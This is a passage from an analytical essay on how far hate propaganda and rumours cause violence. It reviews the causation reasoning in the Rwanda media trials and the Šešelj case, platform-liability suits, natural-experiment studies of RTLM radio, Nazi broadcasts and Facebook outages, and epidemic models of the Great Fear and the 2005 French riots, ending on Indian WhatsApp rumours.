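The judges reversed other convictions for reasons unrelated to causation. They reversed Nahimana's genocide conviction because there was no evidence that he had played an active part in the broadcasts after 6 April. He remained guilty of incitement and persecution as a superior who had failed to stop his staff, and his sentence became 30 years. Barayagwiza received 32 years, partly for supervising roadblocks where militiamen had instructions to kill Tutsi. Ngeze received 35 years for incitement and for helping to run roadblocks in Gisenyi. After the appeal,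 none of the three had a genocide conviction for anything he had published or broadcast.

### Léon Mugesera

Mugesera gave his speech, with its threat about the Nyabarongo river, on 22 November 1992. He then fled Rwanda and settled in Canada in 1993. The Canadian government tried to deport him, alleging that he had urged party militants to kill Tutsi and that people had killed Tutsi the next day, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Mugesera v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2003).

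The Federal Court of Appeal remarked that "making a speech is not a crime in itself" and found that Mugesera's speech was not a crime. The judges read it as a fiery political speech and distrusted the findings of the FIDH commission, which had helped make it notorious. In June 2005, the Supreme Court of Canada overturned their decision in *Mugesera et al. v. Canada (Ministre de la Citoyenneté et de l'Immigration)* (2005). It held that the government could show incitement to genocide without proving a causal link between the speech and any killing. The deportation therefore depended on what Mugesera had meant and what his listeners would have understood, not on whether he had caused the deaths the following day.

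Canada deported him in January 2012. A Rwandan court sentenced him to life in prison in April 2016 for incitement to genocide and other crimes, and an appeals court upheld the sentence in 2020. That November, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Rwanda had violated several of his rights, including his right to a proper defense. The court cases dealt at length with what the speech meant but produced very little evidence about its effect.

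### Vojislav Šešelj

Šešelj led the Serbian Radical Party and recruited volunteers for the wars in Croatia and Bosnia. In March 2016 a majority of the judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted him on every count. They accepted that some of his speeches had called for the expulsion of Croats, but thought he might have given other speeches to support the war effort or his party. They also thought the prosecution had not shown what effect the speeches had on the crimes.

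On 11 April 2018 the appeals judges of the IRMCT, the court that took over the tribunal's remaining cases, convicted Šešelj because of one speech he gave on 6 May 1992 in Hrtkovci, a village in northern Serbia, far from the fighting. About 700 people attended, many of them Serbian refugees from Croatia. Šešelj told them there was no room for Croats in Hrtkovci and proposed giving every refugee family the address of a Croatian family, whose house it could take in exchange for its own in Croatia.

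Over the next four months, Serbs threatened and harassed Croats in the village and pressed them to exchange houses, while the police did little. The number of Croats fell by 76 percent. One man testified that he had exchanged his house "because that is what was said at the rally".

The prosecution argued that the speech itself had forced some of the Croats to leave. The appeals judges rejected this because violence had begun before the rally, when the refugees arrived, and one witness who left had heard about the speech only from an acquaintance. But the judges found that Šešelj had contributed substantially to the later persecution and had therefore instigated it. He had great influence over the crowd, members of the audience were among the persecutors, and their actions closely resembled what he had proposed.

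That reasoning is sound, but it leaves open how many Croats would have stayed if Šešelj had never come, since the refugees needed houses and had already begun to harass their neighbors.

Vojislav Šešelj was convicted of instigating expulsions and persecution in Hrtkovci, not killings. Where killings did follow his speeches, the appeals judges did not find that his words had caused them. In March 1992 he told Serbian fighters in the town of Mali Zvornik to clear Bosnia of Muslims, whom he described with a word for filth. The judges found that no reasonable court could deny that this was a call for ethnic cleansing. But Serbian forces did not attack nearby Zvornik until 8 April, nearly three weeks later, and the judges thought that other factors might have influenced the killers. He also gave two speeches in the Serbian parliament in April, but the prosecution had not shown how widely they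 spread.

The trial judges could not even establish what Šešelj said in a November 1991 speech in Vukovar, a Croatian town, so they had little basis for deciding what it caused. Some witnesses remembered him saying that no "Ustasha", the name of the Croatian fascists of the Second World War, should leave alive. Others remembered him promising Croatian soldiers a fair trial if they surrendered.

The appeals judges could overturn a factual finding only if no reasonable court could have reached it, so they did not rule that the other speeches had no effect. They sentenced Šešelj to ten years. *Vojislav Šešelj Found Guilty of Deportation of Croats* (Total Croatia News, 2018) reported that they counted his time in detention toward the sentence. He had already been detained for more than eleven years.

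### What the judges could see

In both tribunals, the judges looked for a short interval between words and crime, evidence that the perpetrators had heard the words, and a close match between what the speaker urged and what the perpetrators did. These tests are sensible for deciding criminal guilt, but they favor text with quick, specific effects. A license number read on the radio can meet all three, while a newspaper that taught its readers over four years to fear their neighbors could fail them even if it contributed to far more deaths. Verdicts therefore probably understate slow influences, and a criminal court can find a link "not proved" even when it is probably real, as with *Kangura*.

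Wilson had criticized the Rwanda tribunal for making causal claims that the crime of incitement did not require. In *Incitement on Trial* (2017), he argues that international courts have lacked a clear and consistent account of how speech causes crimes, and that prosecutors would often do better to treat inflammatory speakers as accomplices who aided the perpetrators. This approach would fit many of the historical cases, in which the killers already had plans and the words encouraged them. Prosecutors would still need evidence that the speaker made a substantial contribution to the crime, because aiding also requires one.

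Expert testimony can't easily establish that a speech caused a killing. In the Šešelj trial the prosecution called the sociologist Anthony Oberschall, who had analyzed the speeches and their propaganda techniques. Such an expert can explain how propaganda tends to work, but not whether a particular militiaman heard a speech or would have killed without it.

### Suing the platforms

Relatives of people killed after hateful posts have also sued the companies that carried the posts. Plaintiffs in these civil cases need less proof than a prosecutor does, but in the United States they have mostly failed. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that recommending Islamic State content to users did not amount to aiding the group's attack on an Istanbul nightclub, because the connection between the two was too remote.

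American law also protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. In February 2025 a federal appeals court cited this protection when it rejected a suit against Facebook's owner, Meta. The plaintiff was the daughter of a pastor whom a white supremacist had murdered in a Charleston church in 2015. The court also found that she had not plausibly alleged that Facebook's algorithm was a legal cause of the murder. In July 2025 a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss claims against several platforms over the 2022 massacre at a Buffalo supermarket.

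A case in Kenya has gone further. In October 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of supporting rebels and revealed where he lived. Gunmen shot him outside his home on 3 November. His son Abrham and other petitioners sued Meta in Nairobi, where moderators had reviewed posts from the region. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case, but it did not decide whether Meta was responsible for the death. Like the license number on RTLM, the posts identified a person and gave his location. Abrham still has to connect them with the gunmen and show what Facebook's own choices added to what the people who wrote them did.

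## Natural experiments: measuring what hate texts added

Nobody could compare Bugesera with a similar place that missed the broadcast. But sometimes a text happens to reach one village and not a similar one nearby. A natural experiment uses accidental differences like this in place of random assignment. The best-known one on hate speech concerns RTLM, whose signal Rwanda's hills blocked in some villages but not in others.

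### RTLM and the hills

RTLM went on the air in July 1993 with popular music, gossip, jokes and calls from listeners. It soon became more popular than Radio Rwanda, the stiff state station that had broadcast the Nairobi fax the year before. Li (2004), in *Echoes of violence*, draws on interviews he conducted in Rwanda in 2000. One listener remembered that on the morning after President Habyarimana's death, Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM had the news. After extremists took over the government in April 1994, RTLM in effect became its voice and kept broadcasting until the RPF won in July. A survivor told Li that as many as 100 people at a time would listen outdoors and plan the next day's activities around what they heard. But many of the people he met compared the stations and doubted what they heard, including on RTLM, so the station's popularity doesn't show that it moved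 anyone to kill.

RTLM had two transmitters, one on Mount Muhe in the north-west and one in Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott entered their positions and power, along with a detailed terrain map, into radio engineering software to predict where an ordinary receiver would have picked up the station. On average, 19 percent of a village's area had predicted reception, and only 104 of the 1,065 villages he studied had it across half or more of their area.

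The main transmitter stood in the political heartland of the Hutu extremists, where few Tutsi lived, so places near it differed from the rest of the country in ways that also affected the violence. To account for this, he compared villages with different reception within the same commune, and adjusted for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception come mostly from whether a hill happens to stand between the village and the transmitter, and were unrelated to any other village characteristic he could check.

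To measure participation, Yanagizawa-Drott counted the people whom local courts, known as gacaca, later prosecuted for violence in each village. His main equation is, in simplified form,

log(people prosecuted) = β × share of village with reception + controls + commune effect + error

He estimated β at about 0.5, so going from no reception to full reception multiplies the number of participants by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Few villages had close to full reception, so a more realistic comparison is one standard deviation, or about 23 percentage points of coverage. An increase of that size corresponds to 12 to 13 percent more participants.

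Prosecutions could understate participation in villages where RTLM led to more deaths, because fewer witnesses would have survived to accuse anyone. The estimated effect would then be too low. Yanagizawa-Drott checked his result against a 1999–2000 survey of about 2,400 households. Women in villages with better reception had lost more of their children, but only if they had lived there during the genocide, and the difference was mainly in deaths of sons. This fits what historians know, that the killers targeted men and boys more than women and girls.

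He also ran a placebo test to check whether radio of any kind led to more prosecutions. Villages with good reception of Radio Rwanda did not have more prosecutions, and the effect of RTLM stayed about the same when he included both stations.

The test assumes that the two stations broadcast different things. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying “Radio Machete”*, write that the more moderate staff gradually left Radio Rwanda, and that both stations were airing similarly extreme content by the start of the genocide. Li, however, describes Radio Rwanda as largely paralyzed by infighting in the opening weeks, when much of the killing took place. If Li is right, Radio Rwanda is a good placebo for the period that matters most. If Richards and colleagues are right, the result counts against the view that hateful words were enough, because Radio Rwanda broadcast them too and had no measurable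 effect. Perhaps people trusted RTLM more. In either case, the test helps rule out one source of error. Radio Rwanda was the only station in the country in the years after the genocide and could have encouraged people to bring cases, but apparently not enough to distort the figures.

### Where the 51,000 participants come from

Yanagizawa-Drott then used his equations to estimate how many people the courts would have prosecuted if RTLM had never reached anyone. His estimate is about 51,000 people, or 10 percent, below the actual total. He made separate estimates for organized violence, mostly by local militias, and for violence by ordinary civilians.

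| Group | People prosecuted | Added by direct reception | Added by spillovers | Share attributed to RTLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Militias | 77,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 | 29% |
| Civilians | 432,000 | 29,000 | none found | 6.5% |
| Total | 509,000 | 35,000 | 16,000 | 10% |

Subtracting the militias from the 51,000 leaves 29,000 civilians. Taking 6.5 percent of 432,000 gives 28,000 instead because of rounding.

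A spillover is an effect on people who did not receive the text but met people who had. More people joined militia violence in a village if other villages within 10 kilometers had reception, whether or not the village itself did. Reception in villages 10 to 20 kilometers away made no difference. Each additional person with reception in a nearby village had about a fifth of the effect of one in the village itself, but about 20 times as many people lived in the nearby villages.

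Killers interviewed by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld described how this could have worked. Militia reinforcements drove in from the surrounding area to lead bigger attacks, and one man recalled that their enthusiasm put the most pressure on him and his neighbors. Some of the effect attributed to RTLM in the table may therefore have come through pressure from armed men. That pressure still counts as an effect of the broadcasts if those men would have stayed home without them. But the 51,000 people in the estimate can't all be assumed to have joined the violence because of what they themselves heard on the radio.

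The figure of 51,000 is also less certain than it looks. The estimate for civilians, who make up more than half of it, passes only the loosest of the usual statistical tests. If there were no real effect, chance would still produce a result that strong up to one time in ten. The spillover estimate is clearer, but its plausible values go as low as about a quarter of the central estimate. The label "militia" is approximate, because the legal category behind it also covered officials, people who had incited others, and people accused of rape.

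These are figures for participants, and the share of deaths could be quite different. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths if deaths were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption he calls speculative. That figure is likely too low, because militias had better weapons and probably did most of the killing. If militias were responsible for half the deaths, and fewer participants in each group would have meant proportionally fewer deaths, about 18 percent of deaths would be attributable to RTLM.

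Militia violence hardly rose with reception until a large part of a village could hear the station, then rose sharply. Thresholds for joining in would produce this pattern, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of it.

The estimate leaves out any effect RTLM had on all villages equally, such as by helping extremists dominate in Kigali. It also assumes that nothing would have replaced RTLM if it had gone silent, though its backers could have tried to use Radio Rwanda or more face-to-face meetings. Silencing RTLM was a real option. Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, asked other countries to jam the station. The US Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million, and the State Department decided against it.

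### What the killers said

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, Straus tested the popular belief that RTLM had set off the genocide and drawn in most of the killers. He had no village-level measure of reception, so he examined whether several weaker kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion.

If RTLM had set off the violence, the killing should have started first where people could hear the station. Straus had start dates for about two-thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes. He didn't know exactly how far the signal reached, so he tried four possibilities, from national coverage to the capital alone, and none fitted the dates well. The killing began early in some mountainous areas where he expected poor reception, and late in some places close to Kigali.

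This test depends heavily on how powerful the transmitters were. A technician who testified for the prosecution in the Media Case said that the Kigali transmitter had a power of 100 watts and the one on Mount Muhe was weaker. Yanagizawa-Drott, who got his data from the Rwandan government's broadcasting office, gives the Mount Muhe transmitter 1,000 watts. His figure would mean that RTLM reached part of the mountainous north-west, which would make the early violence there easier to explain. If the technician was right, Yanagizawa-Drott's map shows reception in many places that had none.

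Straus also counted inflammatory words in 34 translated transcripts and found the worst language from mid-May onward, after most of the victims were dead. But only four of the 34 came from the first month of the genocide, which is very little evidence. Richards and colleagues criticize the sample for similar reasons. They have since listed 251 RTLM transcripts in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, and could find no translation for 147 of them.

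Straus's best evidence is a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons in 2002. Most said they had joined after someone asked them to in person, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men. When Straus asked for their most important reason for taking part, nobody mentioned the radio. When he asked directly whether the radio had led them to take part, 85 percent said no.

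That leaves 15 percent who said yes, which is more than Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate for the whole country, but the two figures measure different things. Some of those who said yes would surely have killed anyway, and prisoners may like to blame a radio station. Some who said no may have followed a neighbor who had heard RTLM, which would make them part of a spillover without their knowing it. Still, the survey is strong evidence against an effect of 80 percent, the sort of claim Straus set out to test, though not against an effect of 10 percent.

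Perpetrators who said that the radio had incited them had also committed more violence than other perpetrators, and more of them had been leaders. Straus cautions that the radio may not have caused this difference, since the most violent men may have chosen to listen to the most violent station. He concludes that RTLM encouraged some extremists, helped local elites coordinate and showed people who was in power. He hypothesizes that its overall effect was "marginal but real".

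### Reception and listening

Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could have heard RTLM, not who listened to it. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) thinks the difference is large enough to undermine the result. According to the 1991 census, 34 percent of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 percent of people had reception. People elsewhere in Africa carried their radios to fields, markets and bars, and Danning finds signs that Rwandans did too. Most of Rwanda's farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. Danning's best example comes from Li, who heard about a militiaman named Hakiri who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what RTLM had reported.

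Danning is surely right that the measure is crude. But if people in villages with a poor signal heard RTLM anyway, they were not a true comparison group, and the study probably underestimates the station's effect. Errors of this kind usually shrink an estimated effect, and would exaggerate it only if they were connected with violence. Danning suggests they might be, since families may have chosen between hillsides and valley floors partly because of the terrain that affects reception. That is possible, but he doesn't show that it happened.

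He also tested whether knowing a village's RTLM reception helps predict its violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict the remaining quarter, and repeated this many times. For two villages picked at random, the model identified the one with more participants 64.4 percent of the time. Without the reception data, it did so 64.5 percent of the time, so including them did not improve the predictions.

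This objection is weaker than it sounds. The number of participants varied widely between villages, and 20 had none, so a factor that typically changes the number by an eighth will seldom change which of two villages had more. Similarly, a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten is worth taking, but knowing who took it barely helps a doctor predict which patients will have one. Danning's test does show that RTLM was not among the main reasons some villages were much more violent than others, but Yanagizawa-Drott never claimed that it was.

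Danning also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who analyzed the data by commune and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. However, Yanagizawa-Drott's study is convincing because it relies on accidental differences within communes, and averaging over each commune removes them. That leaves only the comparison between regions that he avoided. In earlier work, Nyseth Brehm found that the killing started sooner in communes with better coverage, which conflicts with Straus's findings on timing.

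Danning wrote his article as an employee of FIRE, an American free-speech organization, and disclosed this. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary for general readers, he writes that his work casts "serious doubt" on the idea that such speech inspires ordinary people to attack others. He is milder in the article itself, where he calls Yanagizawa-Drott's findings "relatively modest" and "not entirely inconsistent with prior research".

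The three researchers agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. None of them thinks that RTLM caused most of the violence or that it had no effect. Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott both find the strongest effects among the most committed killers, and Danning suggests this is because militiamen may have gone to nearby villages to look for people RTLM had named. They disagree about whether the effect on ordinary civilians was a few percent or close to nothing, and the evidence on that question is thin.

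Documents showing the power of the Mount Muhe transmitter would help, and so would translations of more tapes from April. It is too late for a reliable survey of who listened. Danning points out that people can walk to a place with better reception, so changes in reception over time are a better test than differences between places. The ideal test would be a transmitter failure lasting several days in April 1994, while the killing was under way.

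### Switching off Facebook

Internet outages provide something close to an experiment. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany during the years when large numbers were arriving. They measured weekly hostility to refugees using posts on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. In weeks with many anti-refugee posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. This pattern weakened or disappeared when Facebook or the local internet connection was down.

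A frightening news story can produce both angry posts and attacks, and towns with many Facebook users may differ from others in many ways. Outages help separate Facebook's effect from these other influences because a technical failure changes neither the news nor the town. The main weakness is that outages are short and attacks are rare, so the crucial comparison relies on few events. Müller and Schwarz also had to estimate local Facebook use from activity on public pages.

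An outage cuts off private messages and groups as well as hateful posts, so people also lose an easy way to arrange to meet. The study is therefore better evidence that Facebook contributed to the attacks than that the wording of any post did. The posts probably affected when and where people attacked more than whether anyone in Germany hated refugees in the first place.

### German radio before and after 1933

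Researchers can also separate the effect of the text from that of the medium when a station changes its message but its transmitters stay in place. This happened twice in Germany. Until 1929, the radio carried music, lectures and very little politics. Then the democratic government added political news that favored its own side, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same network broadcast Nazi propaganda.

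Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared the Nazi vote in districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. In September 1930, the vote had grown more slowly where people could hear the radio, but in March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, it had grown faster there. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2 percent, and 41.0 percent in 1933 instead of 43.9 percent. Radio would then account for about a quarter of the party's gains between November 1932 and March 1933.

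Much of Germany is flat, so the researchers couldn't rely on hills alone and also used distance from the transmitters. The design's main weakness is that transmitters tended to be near cities, so signal strength may partly reflect city life. But it is hard to see why city life would have hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in 1933. The reversal appears even with signal strength held fixed at its level in any one year. Signal strength also did not predict the results of elections held before radio became political, apart from a few chance correlations.

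Adena and colleagues studied persecution as well as votes. From 1929 to 1932, they found no clear link between radio and attacks on Jews or discrimination against them. In 1933 and 1934, such acts were more common in cities with a stronger signal. Later in the decade, radio increased the number of antisemitic letters that readers sent to Streicher's paper, *Der Stürmer*. It also increased early deportations of Jews to concentration camps, which mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans.

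These later effects depended on local history. The researchers used a measure of antisemitism that goes back to the Black Death, when people in some German towns, but not others, murdered their Jewish neighbors. Nazi radio had its greatest effect in places with a record of antisemitism. In places with a sizable Jewish community and no such record, it reduced both letters and deportations.

Adena and colleagues conclude from this that at least some listeners must have responded to the message itself, and that some of them turned against it. If the broadcasts had worked only by signaling that the state would not punish people for attacking Jews, they might have had no effect on tolerant towns, but they shouldn't have made those towns less willing to persecute anyone. This is evidence that propaganda can do more than signal permission. It also suggests that an average effect can hide opposite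 effects in different places, so a researcher who finds no overall effect can't assume that nobody reacted.

### Hitler's speeches

Radio seems to have won the Nazis votes, but Hitler's appearances in person apparently won them very few, even though contemporaries regarded him as a spellbinding speaker. The political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) collected records of his public speeches from 1927 to 1933 and compared the change in the Nazi vote in places near a speech with the change in similar places he had not visited.

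The Nazis chose where Hitler spoke, so this is a weaker natural experiment than one that depends on hills. If they sent him where they expected to gain anyway, the comparison would overstate the speeches' effect, which would make the finding of a small effect more convincing. If they sent him where they were in trouble, the comparison would understate the effect. Newspapers and talk could also have carried news of a speech to the comparison towns, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

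The two studies of the Nazis are compatible. Many people who went to hear Hitler in person had probably already made up their minds about him, while someone who turned on the radio for a concert might hear a political broadcast by chance. Selb and Munzert measured votes, so their result doesn't rule out that a speech led a few people in the audience to attack someone.

### Printed manuals for witch-hunters

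Elections and outages reveal effects over weeks, but some texts, such as Liang Fa's tract, take decades to have an effect. The European witch trials are a rare slow case that researchers have measured. Belief in witches was ancient, but most of the persecution came after the invention of printing. Between 1450 and 1750, courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them.

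In 1487 a German friar and inquisitor, Heinrich Kramer, published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, the first printed handbook for witch-hunters. He portrayed witches as members of a satanic conspiracy against Christian society and told judges how to prosecute them. Earlier writers had expressed similar ideas, but few people outside a small circle of theologians and inquisitors had read their work. By 1650, printers in nine cities had published 28 editions of the *Malleus*.

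Sociologists have compared the dates and places of these editions with the first witch trials in 553 Central European cities, about a quarter of which held at least one. They measured a city's exposure in a given year by adding up the editions printed during the previous ten years, giving less weight to distant ones:

exposure of city i = sum over printing cities j of (editions printed in j ÷ √distance from i to j)

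An edition printed 400 kilometers away thus counts half as much as one printed 100 kilometers away. Cities with more exposure were more likely to begin trials. Cities near others that had recently held trials were also more likely to begin them, which resembles the spillovers in Rwanda. A town council that doubted the book might have been more persuaded by its neighbors' actions. These results held after the researchers accounted for bad weather, religious wars and the strength of local government.

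The *Malleus* was not distributed at random, however. To sell more copies, printers may have printed it where judges were already interested in witches. Demand for persecution would then have produced both the books and the trials. Nobody knows who bought the copies, either. The timing makes it likely that the handbook spread the practice, but its share of the 45,000 executions can't be estimated from this study with nearly the confidence that the Rwandan hills allow.

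### When the effects are larger

Prior hostility has the best support as a condition for a large effect. The German results changed direction with local antisemitism, and in Rwanda the radio seems to have mattered most to men who were already close to violence. Danning cites a similar finding by Chan and colleagues that broadband internet in the United States increased racial hate crimes only in areas with more racism. These findings partly support Mercier's view that propaganda works on people who already agree with it. But in all these places, people with hostile views did more harm when the text reached them.

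Official backing probably matters too, although it is harder to isolate. RTLM spoke for a government whose militias were doing much of the killing. Kramer's book appeared with a papal bull against witchcraft, and only courts could act on it. The German radio broadcasts don't isolate the effect of backing, because both the democratic government in 1930 and the Nazi government in 1933 had the authority of the state behind them. Researchers estimate that the 1930 broadcasts persuaded about 37 percent of the listeners they could have won over and the 1933 broadcasts only about 10 percent, but the Nazi campaign was shorter, and it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. To measure what backing adds, researchers would need to compare places where the same text had official approval with places where it didn't, and none of these studies does that.

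Texts may also do more harm where people have few other sources of information. In Rwanda, the effect of full RTLM coverage was about half as strong in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was 6 percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott found much the same for literacy, and suggests that people who could read had access to newspapers with other views. This is surprising because Rwandan schools had taught ethnic stereotypes, which might have made educated people more receptive. But unlike the hills, schooling was not distributed by chance, so communes with better schools may have differed in other ways. Germans in the 2010s had many newspapers and broadcasters, and Müller and Schwarz still found more attacks where people used Facebook. Other sources may not help much if people don't use them or don't believe them.

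## Traced rumors: from the Great Fear to the Southport riots

The studies of RTLM and German radio estimate the effect of broadcasts, but they can't trace a claim from one person to the next. For a few rumors, enough dated letters, police reports or posts survive to trace them this way. Researchers can then check whether the claim arrived before the violence, and whether a correction reached the people who had heard it.

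### The brigands of 1789

In the second half of July 1789, soon after the fall of the Bastille, people across rural France heard that brigands were coming to cut the unripe grain. In the usual version, nobles had hired them to ruin the peasants and undo the Revolution. No such brigands existed. Some villagers buried their valuables and fled, while others armed themselves. When no attack came, many of the armed men turned on the local landowners. Historians call the episode the Great Fear.

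In 1932 the historian Georges Lefebvre published a collection of dated reports of the panic. Zapperi, Varlet-Bertrand and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology models explain rumour spreading during France’s Great Fear of 1789*, placed such reports on a map of 18th-century roads and worked out which town each town had most probably heard the story from. The panic lasted from 20 July to 6 August and peaked on 30 July. It advanced about 28 miles (45 km) a day, according to Popular Science's *Rumors spread like viruses. The French Revolution proved it*. The Japanese text of Nature Asia's press release, *社会科学:フランス革命期の「大恐怖」における噂の拡散を可視化* (2025), gives 45 km an hour, which must be a slip, since the English text on the same page gives 45 km a day and no horse could have kept up the higher speed.

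Ordinary news traveled much faster than the rumor. *The Two Great Fears of 1789* (Elster, 2010) says it took two days to get from Paris to Lyon, which works out at more than 200 km a day. The rumor was probably slower because people in each place had to hear it, take it seriously and send someone on to the next village.

Epidemiologists often divide a population into those who can still catch a disease, those who can pass it on, and those who have recovered. Zapperi's team applied this scheme to the rumor. Two of its members, Parent and Bastidon (2025), explain in *Epidémiologie de la Grande Peur* that the team's version also allows reinfection, so a place that had calmed down could panic again.

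The most important quantity in such a model is the basic reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each early case produces. Adrien's *How the Great Fear of 1789 spread like a virus!* gives it as 1.5 for the Great Fear. At that rate, one case leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round of transmission. A reproduction number of 1.5 is low compared with that of measles, usually estimated at 12 to 18, but anything above 1 is enough for an epidemic.

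A rumor can also die out without anyone correcting it. In the simplest version of the model, with a reproduction number of 1.5, each place that catches the panic initially passes it to 1.5 others on average. Once a third of the susceptible places have caught it, that average falls to one, because a third of the places a new case could have spread it to have already had it. The average then keeps falling, and the panic starts to shrink.

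Parent and Bastidon offer a political explanation for the end of the Great Fear, but the rumor more likely faded because it had no new places left to spread. The National Assembly abolished feudal privileges on the night of 4 August, and the rumor faded from 6 August. They consider this "more than a coincidence", since the peasants had achieved their aim. But the panic had been declining since 30 July, five days before the vote. News from Paris also took four days to reach Marseilles, so it could hardly have calmed the Pyrenees by 6 August.

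### Were the peasants rational?

The rumor was more likely to reach populous towns with high literacy, high average incomes and expensive wheat, according to Nature Asia. About 40 percent of the affected places were near a postal relay, where couriers changed horses. Parent and Bastidon add that wealth was especially unequal in the affected towns. They see all this as evidence against Elster, who they say blamed the panic on gullible, illiterate peasants.

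Parent and Bastidon's best argument comes from property law. In the south-west, the south-east and up to the north-east of France, a lord who claimed dues from a piece of land had to produce a written title, so he could lose the dues if peasants burned his papers. In much of the center and west, the peasant had to prove that his land was free. Burning the lord's papers achieved nothing there, so peasants asked for a written renunciation instead. In Brittany, the lord's right was tied so closely to the land that destroying the title served no purpose. Parent and Bastidon found that attacks on nobles and their castles were concentrated in the areas where lords had to produce a title. In Cerati's *The Great Fear of 1789 as an epidemic*, Zapperi also describes burning the archives as a way to deprive lords of legal proof.

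This is persuasive about the burning, but it doesn't show that believing in the brigands was rational. A peasant could have had an excellent reason to burn a register and still have been badly wrong about the brigands. Elster calls the fear "completely groundless" and thinks the idea of brigands hired at short notice to cut the grain "verges on the hallucinatory". Yet he also quotes Lefebvre's remark that the peasants who burned the charters "had not calculated so badly". The two sides are partly arguing about different questions, since one is whether the burning was rational and the other is whether the belief was.

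Elster also describes how the story gained support as it spread:

- People who doubted it risked looking like accomplices trying to lull everyone else, so some probably kept quiet.
- Refugees exaggerated the danger so that nobody would call them cowards.
- Villages rang the tocsin, a violent and irregular pealing of the church bells, which neighboring villages could hear. It conveyed alarm without making any claim that a listener could check.
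- Men who came to help a village could be mistaken for the brigands.

None of these would be visible in a model that only records when the panic reached each town.

The link with literacy may partly reflect who kept records. Lefebvre relied on letters and written accounts, and towns where more people could write, or where couriers stopped, were more likely to leave a dated report. The 40 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many unaffected towns were near a relay. Relays also did more than carry news. *The Road to Rebellion* (Albertus and Gay, 2025) found that new relays built before the Revolution were associated with more rebellions against soldiers, police and courts. Albertus and Gay attribute this to the greater presence of the state, whose messengers and postmasters became visible in the countryside.

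Hungry people had already revolted in the spring of 1789 without a rumor of a national plot, so the rumor was not necessary for a peasant revolt. According to Elster, no region had both a spring revolt and a Great Fear. The rumor seems to have affected the timing, because it put armed men on the roads in most of France within about two weeks. Bad news from the provinces reached the Assembly in two waves, around 28 July and 2 August. Many deputies owned land, and they gave up feudal privileges two days after the second wave.

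Popular Science puts the death toll of the Great Fear at under 20. Elster cites the sociologist John Markoff, who found violence against people in only 3 percent of incidents directed at lords, and property damage in 53 percent. The story was about as frightening as the one on Radio Rwanda in 1992, but the crowds in 1789 could get most of what they wanted by burning documents, and no official was directing them to kill.

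### The same curve after a true report

On 27 October 2005, two teenagers died in an electrical substation in Clichy-sous-Bois, a poor suburb of Paris, while trying to escape a police patrol. Riots spread to more than 800 French municipalities over the next three weeks, although most rioters stayed in their own neighborhoods.

Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemiological modelling of the 2005 French riots*, counted incidents such as burned cars in police reports for each municipality and day. For a single town, their model is

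change in rioting per day = βσλ − ωλ

where λ is the expected number of riot incidents per day, σ is the reserve of incidents that could still happen, β measures how readily people join in, and ω is the rate at which rioters stop. After the initial shock, the riot grows only if the reproduction number, βσ/ω, is greater than 1. Rioters stopped after about four days on average, whether because of arrest, fear or fatigue.

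The full model links the towns and gives nearby riots more influence than distant ones. It reproduced the timing and size of the riots with fewer than ten adjustable parameters and one social statistic, the number of young men who had left school without a diploma. When Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues removed the effect of distance, the model no longer produced a wave. They infer that personal ties and physical proximity mattered even though everyone in France could see the riots on television. The model also fitted better when joining depended on the number of rioters rather than their share of the population, as one would expect if people feel safer in a bigger crowd.

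The 2005 riots rose and fell much as the Great Fear did, although a real event set them off. An epidemic curve is therefore not evidence that a falsehood caused the unrest. It is also not enough to determine whether people believed a claim or simply copied their neighbors.

In Argenteuil, north-west of Paris, rioting began sooner than the model predicted. The interior minister had given a speech there on 25 October that many residents of the suburbs found provocative, and his words may have hastened the rioting. But this is only one town, and a model of hundreds of towns will miss a few by chance.

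### Kidnapping rumors in India

In 2017 and 2018, Indians received WhatsApp messages warning that gangs were kidnapping children. Some came with a video of men on a motorcycle snatching a child from the street. The clip came from a child-safety film made in Karachi, Pakistan, but someone had cut the ending, in which the men bring the child back and hold up a sign with the film's message.

In May 2017 mobs in the Indian state of Jharkhand killed seven men in a single day. The data journalism site IndiaSpend counted 33 deaths in 69 attacks between January 2017 and early July 2018. Many of the victims were strangers to the area. On 1 July 2018 villagers in Rainpada, Maharashtra, beat five men from a nomadic community to death after one of them reportedly spoke to a child at the market. A few days earlier, a mob in Tripura had killed a man whom the state government had hired to travel with a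 loudspeaker telling people the rumors were false.

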